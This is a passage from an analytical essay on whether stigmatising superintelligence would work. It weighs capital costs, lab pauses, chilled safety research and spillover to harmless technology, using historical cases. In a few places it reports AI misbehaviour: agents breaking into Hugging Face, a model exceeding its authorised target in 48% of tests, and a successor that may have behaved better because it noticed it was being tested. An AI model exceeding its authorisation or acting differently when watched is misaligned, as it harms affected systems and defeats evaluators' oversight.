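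Between 1965 and 2006, investors who stayed in "sin stocks" earned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than similar shares returned. Lucky court results may have inflated tobacco's returns, but without tobacco the advantage was still about 2.5% a year. The companies were valued 15–20% lower than similar companies and relied more on debt, which attracts less attention than shares. Fear of lawsuits accounts for part of the higher return, so shame alone may have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, the study missed any company that never sold shares because too many investors would have shunned it.

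Stigma therefore made capital more expensive but did not cut it off, and it rewarded people who ignored it. The same discount would hurt an AI company more than a tobacco company, which needs little new money to keep making cigarettes. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale on record. At a valuation 15–20% lower, the same shares would have raised $12 to $16 billion less. That loss would be serious, but it would not stop a company that could still raise $65 billion. The record sale also shows that investors do not yet attach this stigma to AI.

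More expensive capital may also change how a company behaves. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that polluting companies pollute more when their financing costs rise, while clean companies hardly change when theirs fall. In a 2024 draft of the paper, covering 2002 to 2020, they reported that the dirtiest fifth of companies emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the cleanest fifth. They also reported that when a dirty company's shares returned 10%, its emissions fell the next year by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue, more than the average clean company emitted per million dollars.

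Their explanation is that clean equipment takes longer to pay for itself. A project that pays C next year, with payments growing at a rate g, is worth C/(r − g), where r is now the cost of capital. Suppose a dirty project pays 10 a year for ever, and a clean one pays 5 next year and grows by 5% a year. At a cost of capital of 10%, both are worth 100. At 12%, the dirty project is worth 83 and the clean one 71, so the company chooses the dirty one.

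Safety research also tends to bring benefits late, and an AI company short of money might cut it first and rush out its next product. In the displacement model, that would raise the hazard posed by everyone still working. But Hartzmark and Shue also say that a large enough rise in the cost of capital shrinks a dirty company's total emissions, even as its emissions per dollar of revenue rise. They consider divestment counterproductive only for investors who want cleaner production, not for those who want less of it. Campaigners for a taboo want no superintelligence at all, so they are closer to the investors who want less. The comparison is imperfect, because halving a cement works' output halves the damage, whereas one small, desperate AI company could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hartzmark and Shue also studied mostly ordinary financial shocks, and had to assume that companies would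 respond to a boycott in the same way.

They also found that green investors gave dirty companies little reward for improving. A stigma on all advanced AI would have the same fault, since a company that doubled its spending on safety would be just as disreputable as before.

### A careful laboratory at the frontier

AI companies say they build technology they fear because others would build it if they stopped. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need the most capable models, because large models behave differently from small ones and the worst dangers may appear only in models near human level. The company acknowledged that this research could speed up development of the technology it was meant to make safe.

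In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive also argues that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety methods that others adopt and attracting recruits whom rivals also want. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

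This argument requires a new laboratory to reduce the risk from its rivals by at least as much as it adds. In the displacement model, a laboratory with a hazard of 1 can do this by taking at least a fifth of a unit of work from rivals with a hazard of 5 for each unit it does, or by making those rivals safer. If it is only a quarter less dangerous than they are, it has to displace three-quarters of a unit. A company that brings new money and talent into a growing industry may displace very little.

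Any founder who feels more responsible than the competition can use the same argument. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with the technology, and OpenAI employees who wanted more attention to safety left to start Anthropic in 2021. The unilateralist's curse applies to self-assessment here, because the people who most overrate their own care are the most likely to enter. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. If every company makes that judgement for itself, the most optimistic one will still carry on.

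In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top", and that this encourages others to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and so not worth the racing. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. But if Amodei is right that good practice can make the risk very small, a leading company that spreads it could do more good than its speed does harm. The disagreement is again about how far care can reduce the risk. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic allowed for a pessimistic case in which nobody can control such systems. It said that developers must not build them in that case, and that its own role would be to sound the alarm.

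Anthropic has already weakened one promise because of this argument. In February 2026 it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that the company turned some measures it had promised to take alone into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic remained committed to other measures whatever its rivals did, including protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".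 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's account, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its promises if others did not make similar ones.

Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept those words in a later version. So the company relaxed its promises because of displacement it expected but had not seen.

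### What rivals did in 2026

Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another's precautions. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* credits the original policy with probably helping to prompt similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although its author doubted that Anthropic would pause when the time came. But a written framework is easier to copy than a pause, so a pause would be a better test of whether companies follow one another.

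In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then revealed a pause of several weeks, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to help create a way to slow development if necessary, and both companies endorsed their letter within hours. Neither company used the other's trouble as a chance to speed up, which is the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts. But each had just had accidents of its own and may have been reacting to those rather than to its rival.

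Anthropic's next delay is a cleaner test. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would put off training its next model for at least six weeks, and said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day proposing limits on how intelligent AI should become. They echoed Anthropic's concerns but did not announce a matching delay. Six weeks is too short for many customers to leave, so even if displacement stays low, it could be much higher in a pause of several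 years.

This record covers a few American companies whose leaders already say they are worried, so it gives no reason to expect the same from a Chinese company or a military laboratory. Even some worried employees doubt that separate decisions by each company will be enough. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI saying that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify.

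Companies that slow down together leave fewer rivals to take up the work, but they may face penalties under American competition law. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit alleging that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. A company that stops by itself avoids this legal risk, but its rivals can then take its customers.

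## Whether stigma would chill safety research

The careful developers who might stop under a taboo also do much of the research on making AI safe. Some of that research needs the systems a taboo would condemn, which is one reason Belrose expected a pause to backfire. A stigma could also discourage research that no law forbade, if people stopped distinguishing scientists who study a danger from those who create it. Two American restrictions on biological research give some idea of how much useful work might be lost.

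### Twenty-one paused projects

Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn which mutations would make it spread more easily or kill more people. Supporters of this gain-of-function research call it preparation for the next pandemic, because the same mutations could arise in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of this work.

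The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier to mammals or better at spreading between them through the respiratory tract. According to guidance from the U.S. Government (2014), agencies withheld new money for such experiments, halted those under contract and asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily. Privately funded work could continue.

Officials tried to spare protective research by leaving computer modelling and most testing of naturally occurring viruses out of the funding pause, so flu surveillance generally needed no exemption. Agency heads could also exempt experiments that were urgently necessary for public health or national security. But the pause still covered some useful work, such as adapting the MERS virus to small animals. Discover explains that scientists have to do this because they have no small animals in which to study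 the virus as it occurs in nature. Within a week of the announcement, scientists told a federal advisory committee that the pause had halted important public health research, according to KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins later put the number at 21 and said that ten had received exemptions. It is unclear from the article how many of the ten served surveillance or vaccines. The other eleven stayed on hold; eight were on flu and three on MERS, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*. The government had planned a 12-month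 review, but the pause lasted 38 months.

The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a permanent review procedure, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Senior officials would ask whether the altered virus was a plausible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. Collins thought this changed little, because NIH had already been approving exceptions one at a time.

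Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said that such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic. If he was right, the pause did very little harm to preparedness. Eleven projects are too few to settle the question statistically. AI companies argue much as the virologists did, saying that they have to build dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe. Before we count a restriction as a loss to safety, we need to know whether the research was protective, and the people whose jobs depend on that research are not the best judges.

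### Tuberculosis and the order of May 2025

President Trump restricted the field again on 5 May 2025 with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It applied to biological agents in general, whereas the 2014 pause had applied to three groups of viruses, and it covered more kinds of change, such as making a microbe resistant to drugs. In June, NIH began ending support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspending support elsewhere (NIH, 2025).

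By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and officials had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended, 12 of them under the clause on drug resistance. The group objected that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies were looking for genes that already help the bacterium survive antibiotics or escape the immune system, and that some were trying to weaken the bacterium.

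NIH's own staff had tried to make this distinction and had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, put them back on the list. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that its staff had acted inappropriately in shortening the list themselves. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) warned that the suspensions would hold back new treatments and diagnostic tests. Scientific societies have an interest in keeping grants, but NIH's account confirms that it suspended projects its own experts had cleared. Officials can expect far more blame for wrongly clearing a dangerous project than for stopping a harmless one, so they have an incentive to interpret a broad rule broadly.

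The permanent rules came out on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They judge a project by its possible consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent panel. It allows purely computational work unless certain foreign countries or institutions are involved. Scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpectedly dangerous result can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, which gives them a reason to avoid research close to what the policy bans.

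The suspensions continue until agencies issue their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the panel. Some tuberculosis researchers could therefore wait about eighteen months for a decision on work that NIH's experts had already judged safe.

### Stem cells after 2001

The American limits on embryo research came from a moral objection, which makes them closer to a taboo. In 1995 Congress passed the Dickey–Wicker amendment, which forbade federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos. Three years later James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used money from a biotechnology company to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain these cells, but government lawyers decided that the cells themselves were not embryos, so NIH was preparing to fund research on the cells when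 George W. Bush became president.

In August 2001 Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing stem-cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. He did not limit private or state funding. The federal government had never funded such research before, but scientists had hoped for more, and many of the approved lines were of little use for treating patients.

To measure the effect of Bush's policy, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how often later papers from the United States and from other countries cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists had also discovered it in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If American stem-cell research fell behind foreign research while American work on RNA interference did not, the policy was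 the likely cause.

They found that American output was 35–40% lower than they would otherwise have expected. The gap with other countries was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a gap. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

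Rich universities could replace the federal money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep this work physically separate from anything the government paid for, which many laboratories could not afford. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work on embryonic stem cells because it took time and resources from other projects.

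The policy may not have caused the whole decline. Bush announced it in August 2001, and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication, so much of the 2001 gap probably reflects uncertainty after the 2000 election. Some scientists may also have switched to animal or adult stem cells. When Furman and colleagues used those fields as the comparison, American embryonic research fell significantly behind only in 2002 and 2003.

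American stem-cell research recovered because donors and foreign governments did not share Bush's objection. AI research could not recover in the same way if a taboo on it spread to donors and other countries. But donors who condemn superintelligence need not condemn safety research. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, has also funded AI safety research.

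### "Women at risk"

Formal limits prohibit some research or deny it government funding. Scientists self-censor when they avoid research that is still allowed. This self-censorship is harder to measure because a study that nobody starts leaves no record.

For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011), Kempner, Merz and Bosk interviewed 41 academics at leading American universities in 2002 and 2003, in fields from microbiology to sociology. About half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unwritten rules, according to a CBS News report on the study's early results. The constraint they mentioned most often was the expectation of punishment. They learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues, such as an addiction researcher who left the field after losing state funding for a study of controlled drinking. They avoided certain subjects even though nine in ten disagreed that a journal should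 reject a paper because its results clashed with social norms.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied a controversy in which scientists lost no grant money. In July 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and failed by two votes. That October a congressional aide mistakenly sent NIH a conservative lobby group's list of more than 250 grants. NIH reviewed and defended every grant on the list, and withdrew none.

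Three years later, 82 of the 162 scientists involved answered Kempner's survey. About half had removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Four changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them gave up academic research. About a tenth felt only pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger.

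These figures may exaggerate the chilling effect, because half of the scientists did not reply and those who had suffered most had more reason to reply. The survey also had no comparison group. All but eight of the respondents had since applied to NIH again, so most had stayed in research. Still, public criticism that changed no rules and cancelled no grants seems to have led about a quarter of the respondents to change what they studied. There is little newer evidence, and Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, a 2026 survey report, notes that data on how recent policies have affected research agendas are scarce.

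AI safety researchers could also rename their projects. Someone who trains models to lie, to learn how to detect lying, might call the project reliability research. The work would continue, but colleagues would have more trouble finding it, and inspectors enforcing a ban might become suspicious. The inspectors would have some reason for suspicion, since Swedish scientists continued some bomb design work under the label of protection research.

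### Which research needs stronger models

A ban on building more capable AI would affect some safety research much more than the rest.

| What the research needs | Examples | What a ban on stronger models would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour; checking whether older safety methods still work | Most new work, once researchers had thoroughly studied the strongest permitted model |
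| Existing models | Examining how models work internally; training models to deceive in order to test lie detectors; limiting what agents can do | Little, unless the ban also covered dangerous traits |
| No models | Mathematical theory; ways to inspect data centres; law | Nothing directly |

Research on existing models is the most vulnerable to careless drafting. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop or possess a system with even one precursor trait, and it lists the capacity to deceive humans as one. A scientist who trained a small model to lie in order to test a lie detector could break that law, much as biologists studying drug-resistant tuberculosis ran into trouble under the 2025 order. The limits on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also apply to safety researchers who wanted to train a model from scratch.

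There is good evidence that some questions require the newest models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI devised a test of whether a model would exceed its instructions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Research on Sol alone would therefore have given the wrong picture of Astra. But Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research found its own tests less informative as a result. Astra may have scored perfectly partly because it knew it was being tested, and researchers could not have investigated that effect in a model that seldom noticed.

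### The time a halt would buy

Supporters of a halt can accept that it would stop some safety research. They argue that it would give scientists more time for the rest, much of which is unfinished. Nobody can fully explain how today's models reach their answers, and nobody has yet tried an inspection system between rival powers. A halt would also let scientists study one generation of models thoroughly before the next replaced it.

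A taboo would let scientists do more safety research before superintelligence arrived only if it delayed superintelligence long enough to make up for slowing their work. Suppose that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five years, and that stigma cut the output of safety research by 40%, roughly the fall in American stem-cell research. Scientists would then need about eight years and four months (5/0.6 years) to do what they could otherwise have done in five, so the taboo would have to delay superintelligence by at least three years and four months. A worldwide halt lasting ten years would be more than enough. But if the taboo chilled safety research in America and a secret or foreign project built superintelligence only a year late, scientists would have done less than without the taboo.

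This calculation treats all safety research as equally useful. Anthropic has argued that the decisive problems may appear only in models close to superintelligence. If so, extra years spent on today's models would help less. But a ban confined to superintelligence would still let researchers build models somewhat stronger than today's.

Legislators could reduce the harm by exempting safety research, as officials exempted almost half of the paused virus projects. The exemption would have to be quick and clear, and cover people who deliberately create dangerous behaviour in small models. It could not cover every project labelled safety research, because AI companies already use that label for building the most capable models.

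## Whether stigma would spread to harmless technology

Safety researchers work with the systems that worry campaigners, but a stigma on superintelligence could also reach unrelated AI, such as software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops give some idea of how a stigma spreads and what harm that can do.

### Dread, disgust and labels

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who led the 2026 survey on nuclear strikes, has spent decades studying why people fear some technologies more than others. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he found that much of the difference arises because people dread risks that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, and distrust those that are new, invisible or slow to do harm. The more they dread a technology, the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Students and members of an American civic group both ranked nuclear power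 as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, who judged risk mostly by expected deaths, ranked it 20th.

Superintelligence would score high on both qualities, and ordinary AI already scores fairly high on the second, because few people can see how it works. People's general feeling about a technology also affects how they judge its risks and benefits. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that people who read that nuclear power was very beneficial also tended to think it safer, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. Information about risks likewise changed how people judged benefits, so a campaign that convinces people that advanced AI is deadly may also lower their opinion of AI's benefits.

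A name can be enough to spread a stigma. In a 1986 experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, volunteers watched sugar go into two bottles and then stuck a "sodium cyanide" label on one. They were reluctant to drink sugar water made from that bottle, even though they knew it contained sugar. Doctors dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging in the 1980s, partly because it alarmed patients, although the scanner uses no radioactive material. "AI" is a much broader label that covers both spam filters and the systems that campaigners fear.

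Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, surveyed Americans and found that 64% opposed genetically modified food. Most of these opponents, 45% of the whole sample, agreed that governments should prohibit it no matter how great the benefits or how small the risks. These absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted than other respondents. The same attitude toward superintelligence would make a taboo hard to bargain away, but it could also make an overbroad taboo hard to correct, because people who refuse to weigh risks and benefits will not care that a particular product is harmless.

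Edward Royzman and colleagues disputed the finding in 2020. They argued that most of these opponents still judge the food by its consequences, and reject it because they think it is unsafe or useless. If so, good evidence could change their minds, but such evidence has been available for a long time. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no sign that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

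### Reactors in Germany and Japan

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. The 2019 version put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from air pollution, which killed about 1,100 additional people a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, with deaths still accounting for most of it. Both versions estimated that the closures cost much more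 than they could have saved Germany on accidents and waste.

Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and replaced their output by burning imported fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that people heated their homes less because of the higher prices, and that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The accident itself caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, nearly all from the evacuation. This comparison understates the difference, because the 1,280 deaths cover only 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population.

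These figures measure the cost of closing reactors, and stigma was only one cause of the closures. After a serious accident, Japan had good reason to inspect its other plants. Stigma explains Germany's closures better than Japan's, because Germany's reactors were not exposed to tsunamis and had not changed since the government extended their working lives the previous autumn.

### What stopped new reactors

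Critics say the nuclear industry priced itself out of the market, and for new plants in the United States they have a strong case. Until the 2010s, every American reactor ordered after 1973 was cancelled, so the trouble began well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity had slowed and interest rates had risen. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, attribute more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, in a state whose government supported them.

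Stigma can also raise costs by lengthening lawsuits and encouraging regulators to add rules they would not apply to a less frightening industry. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold any electricity, largely because local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Nobody has cleanly separated stigma's effect on costs from that of ordinary mismanagement. Cost alone cannot explain why Germany closed reactors it had already paid for, so those closures are better evidence of stigma than the plants nobody built.

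Attitudes to nuclear power have since improved. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who favoured more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 56% in 2024. Technology companies then turned to nuclear power for steady electricity for their data centres. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could restart it. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The following month, Google and Amazon made deals with designers of small reactors. A stigma can therefore fade when people need the stigmatised technology, but this one took about forty years to fade.

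### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die soon afterwards. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, biologists working in Switzerland and Germany, produced rice containing beta-carotene, which makes the grains yellow and which the body turns into vitamin A. The first version contained very little, but in 2005 scientists at the company Syngenta announced one with up to 23 times as much.

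In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice, eight years after activists tore up a trial field there. The country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, in a case brought by Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists. The judges relied on a constitutional right to a healthy environment and on the lack of full scientific certainty that the rice was safe. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but farmers still could not legally plant the rice in 2025. No other country had approved it for growing by then, although the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had cleared it as food.

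Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. The estimate depends on the assumptions that the rice was ready, that people would have eaten it and that it would have worked.

Critics doubt all three. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development scholar Dominic Glover argue that breeding problems caused much of the delay, and trials reported in 2014 found that the rice yielded less than local varieties. Vitamin capsules and fortified food were already reducing the deficiency in the Philippines. A trial on Chinese children did find that the rice supplied vitamin A well, but the researchers had not properly told the parents that it was genetically modified, and the journal retracted the paper in 2015. Many farmers also worried about depending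 on a foreign company's patents. Syngenta and the inventors let farmers who earned less than $10,000 a year use the rice for free and replant their own seed, which answers much of that complaint, though the company still controls the terms.

These are good objections to particular trials and contracts, but weaker reasons for a court to ban planting altogether, because requiring full certainty would also rule out many ordinary crops. It is fair to blame stigma for some of the delay, but nobody knows how much.

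### Zambia, 2002

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified, and President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it poison. A delegation of Zambian scientists toured South Africa, Europe and the United States and advised him that the evidence on safety was inconclusive. Neighbouring countries accepted the maize once it was milled, so that farmers could not plant it, but Zambia refused even the flour. Aid agencies had to remove grain already in the country, and hungry villagers broke into at least one store. The agencies found other food, and the widely predicted famine did not happen, though there is no reliable count of deaths.

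Americans had been eating the same genetically modified maize for years, but Zambian officials also feared that it would mix with local plants and that the country would lose its exports to Europe, where shoppers disliked such food. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that European attitudes shaped what much poorer countries would allow. A rich country's campaign against advanced AI could similarly discourage a hospital from using harmless AI in a country that took no part in the debate.

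Zambia's critics tend to overlook consent. The United States gave grain from its own farms, though it could have given money to buy unmodified maize in Africa, and aid agencies had earlier distributed modified food without telling the people who ate it. A government that learns this has some reason to distrust later assurances.

### Bombs and power stations

But a stigma does not always spread. For decades the nuclear taboo coexisted with enthusiasm for civilian reactors. In December 1953 President Eisenhower, who had complained that year about the "tabu" on atomic weapons, proposed at the United Nations that governments share nuclear technology for medicine, farming and electricity. Japan, the only country attacked with nuclear weapons, opened its first commercial reactor in 1966 and by 2010 got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power.

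Part of the reason is that the taboo forbade exploding a nuclear weapon in war, which is clearly different from running a power station. Governments also worked hard to keep the two apart. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote civilian uses and check that nobody diverted material to weapons, and in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty they recognized an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The separation was never complete. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and people who protested against reactors were often worried about bombs too. But fear of reactors grew most after reactor accidents, which suggests that the taboo on weapons did not by itself turn people against nuclear power.

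People also make exceptions for technology that plainly helps them. Bacteria with a human gene have produced insulin for diabetics since 1982, and many countries that resist modified crops use this insulin without protest. To adopt Golden Rice, farmers and parents had to accept something unfamiliar for a benefit they might never notice.

The separation would be harder for AI in one respect, because campaigners want to forbid building a system, and developers build permitted and forbidden systems with the same chips, methods and staff. But many people use AI themselves and can judge its everyday benefits, which was never true of reactors.

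### What the precursor list would catch

The Sanders and Casar bill tries to separate the AI it restricts from harmless technology. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced text tightens the first of the bill's two tests for superintelligence, so that a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks and no longer just match them. The temporary pause applies to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Training software that only reads X-rays usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so Casar was right to tell reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

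The ban on precursor characteristics is based on what a system can do rather than its size. Reason and Roll Call together name five of the six characteristics, and each of these, taken literally, describes something useful.

| Forbidden capacity | Useful systems that may have it |
|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Assistants that write and test software |
| Hack into computers | Tools that find security flaws so that owners can fix them |
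| Help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Models that propose new drugs |
| Deceive humans | Programs that play poker |
| Modify its own functions | Medical software that keeps learning from new patients |

The third row is a problem for medicine. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a model that searched for new drugs and avoided toxic ones. In an experiment they published in 2022, they told it to seek toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous than VX. Anyone who has such a model has a system that can help design chemical weapons.

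A court might decide that a model limited to molecules is not a precursor, because it could hardly "lead to" superintelligence, as the bill requires. But a court could also decide that any system with a listed trait automatically counts as one. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and a company that knew about the 2022 experiment and carried on might look reckless. Few investors would want to take on that legal risk.

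Casar also spoke warmly about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", but judges will apply the bill's text rather than his stated hopes. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) warns that loose definitions matter more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to define a term, so the sponsors could let the new department exempt medical models, or they could write the exemption themselves. Neither approach would be enough for medical tools built on general-purpose models, because those models can write code and may also exceed the 10^25 threshold.

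A shorter list would fit a taboo better. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying that the bill would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Hardly anyone wants a drug-discovery program with that ability. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would also spare most medical software, but it would need to define the term, which Reason notes appears only once in the present bill, without a definition. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A ban would have to specify whether such use counts as recursive self-improvement.

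*Article II* of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This rule would put a large medical model under suspicion despite its purpose, but not a small one, however capable.

A broad bill does not prove that a stigma is broad, but the moratorium on data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 is better evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its text, which would stop the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects" until Congress passed a comprehensive law. That would delay a data centre for cancer research as well as one for superintelligence. But people object to data centres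 for many reasons, including electricity bills and lost jobs. Hostility to AI in general would exist without a taboo on superintelligence, and a clear taboo might direct some of it at a narrower target.

### Too wide or too narrow

If an overbroad stigma on AI caused 1,100 deaths a year, the higher estimate for Germany's nuclear phase-out, it would kill 22,000 people over 20 years. With eight billion people alive, the stigma would prevent more deaths than it caused if its extra breadth reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about one in 360,000. If AI could otherwise have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the stigma would cause 12 million deaths over the same period, and the break-even reduction would be about one in 670. Many AI researchers think the risk of extinction is far greater than either figure.

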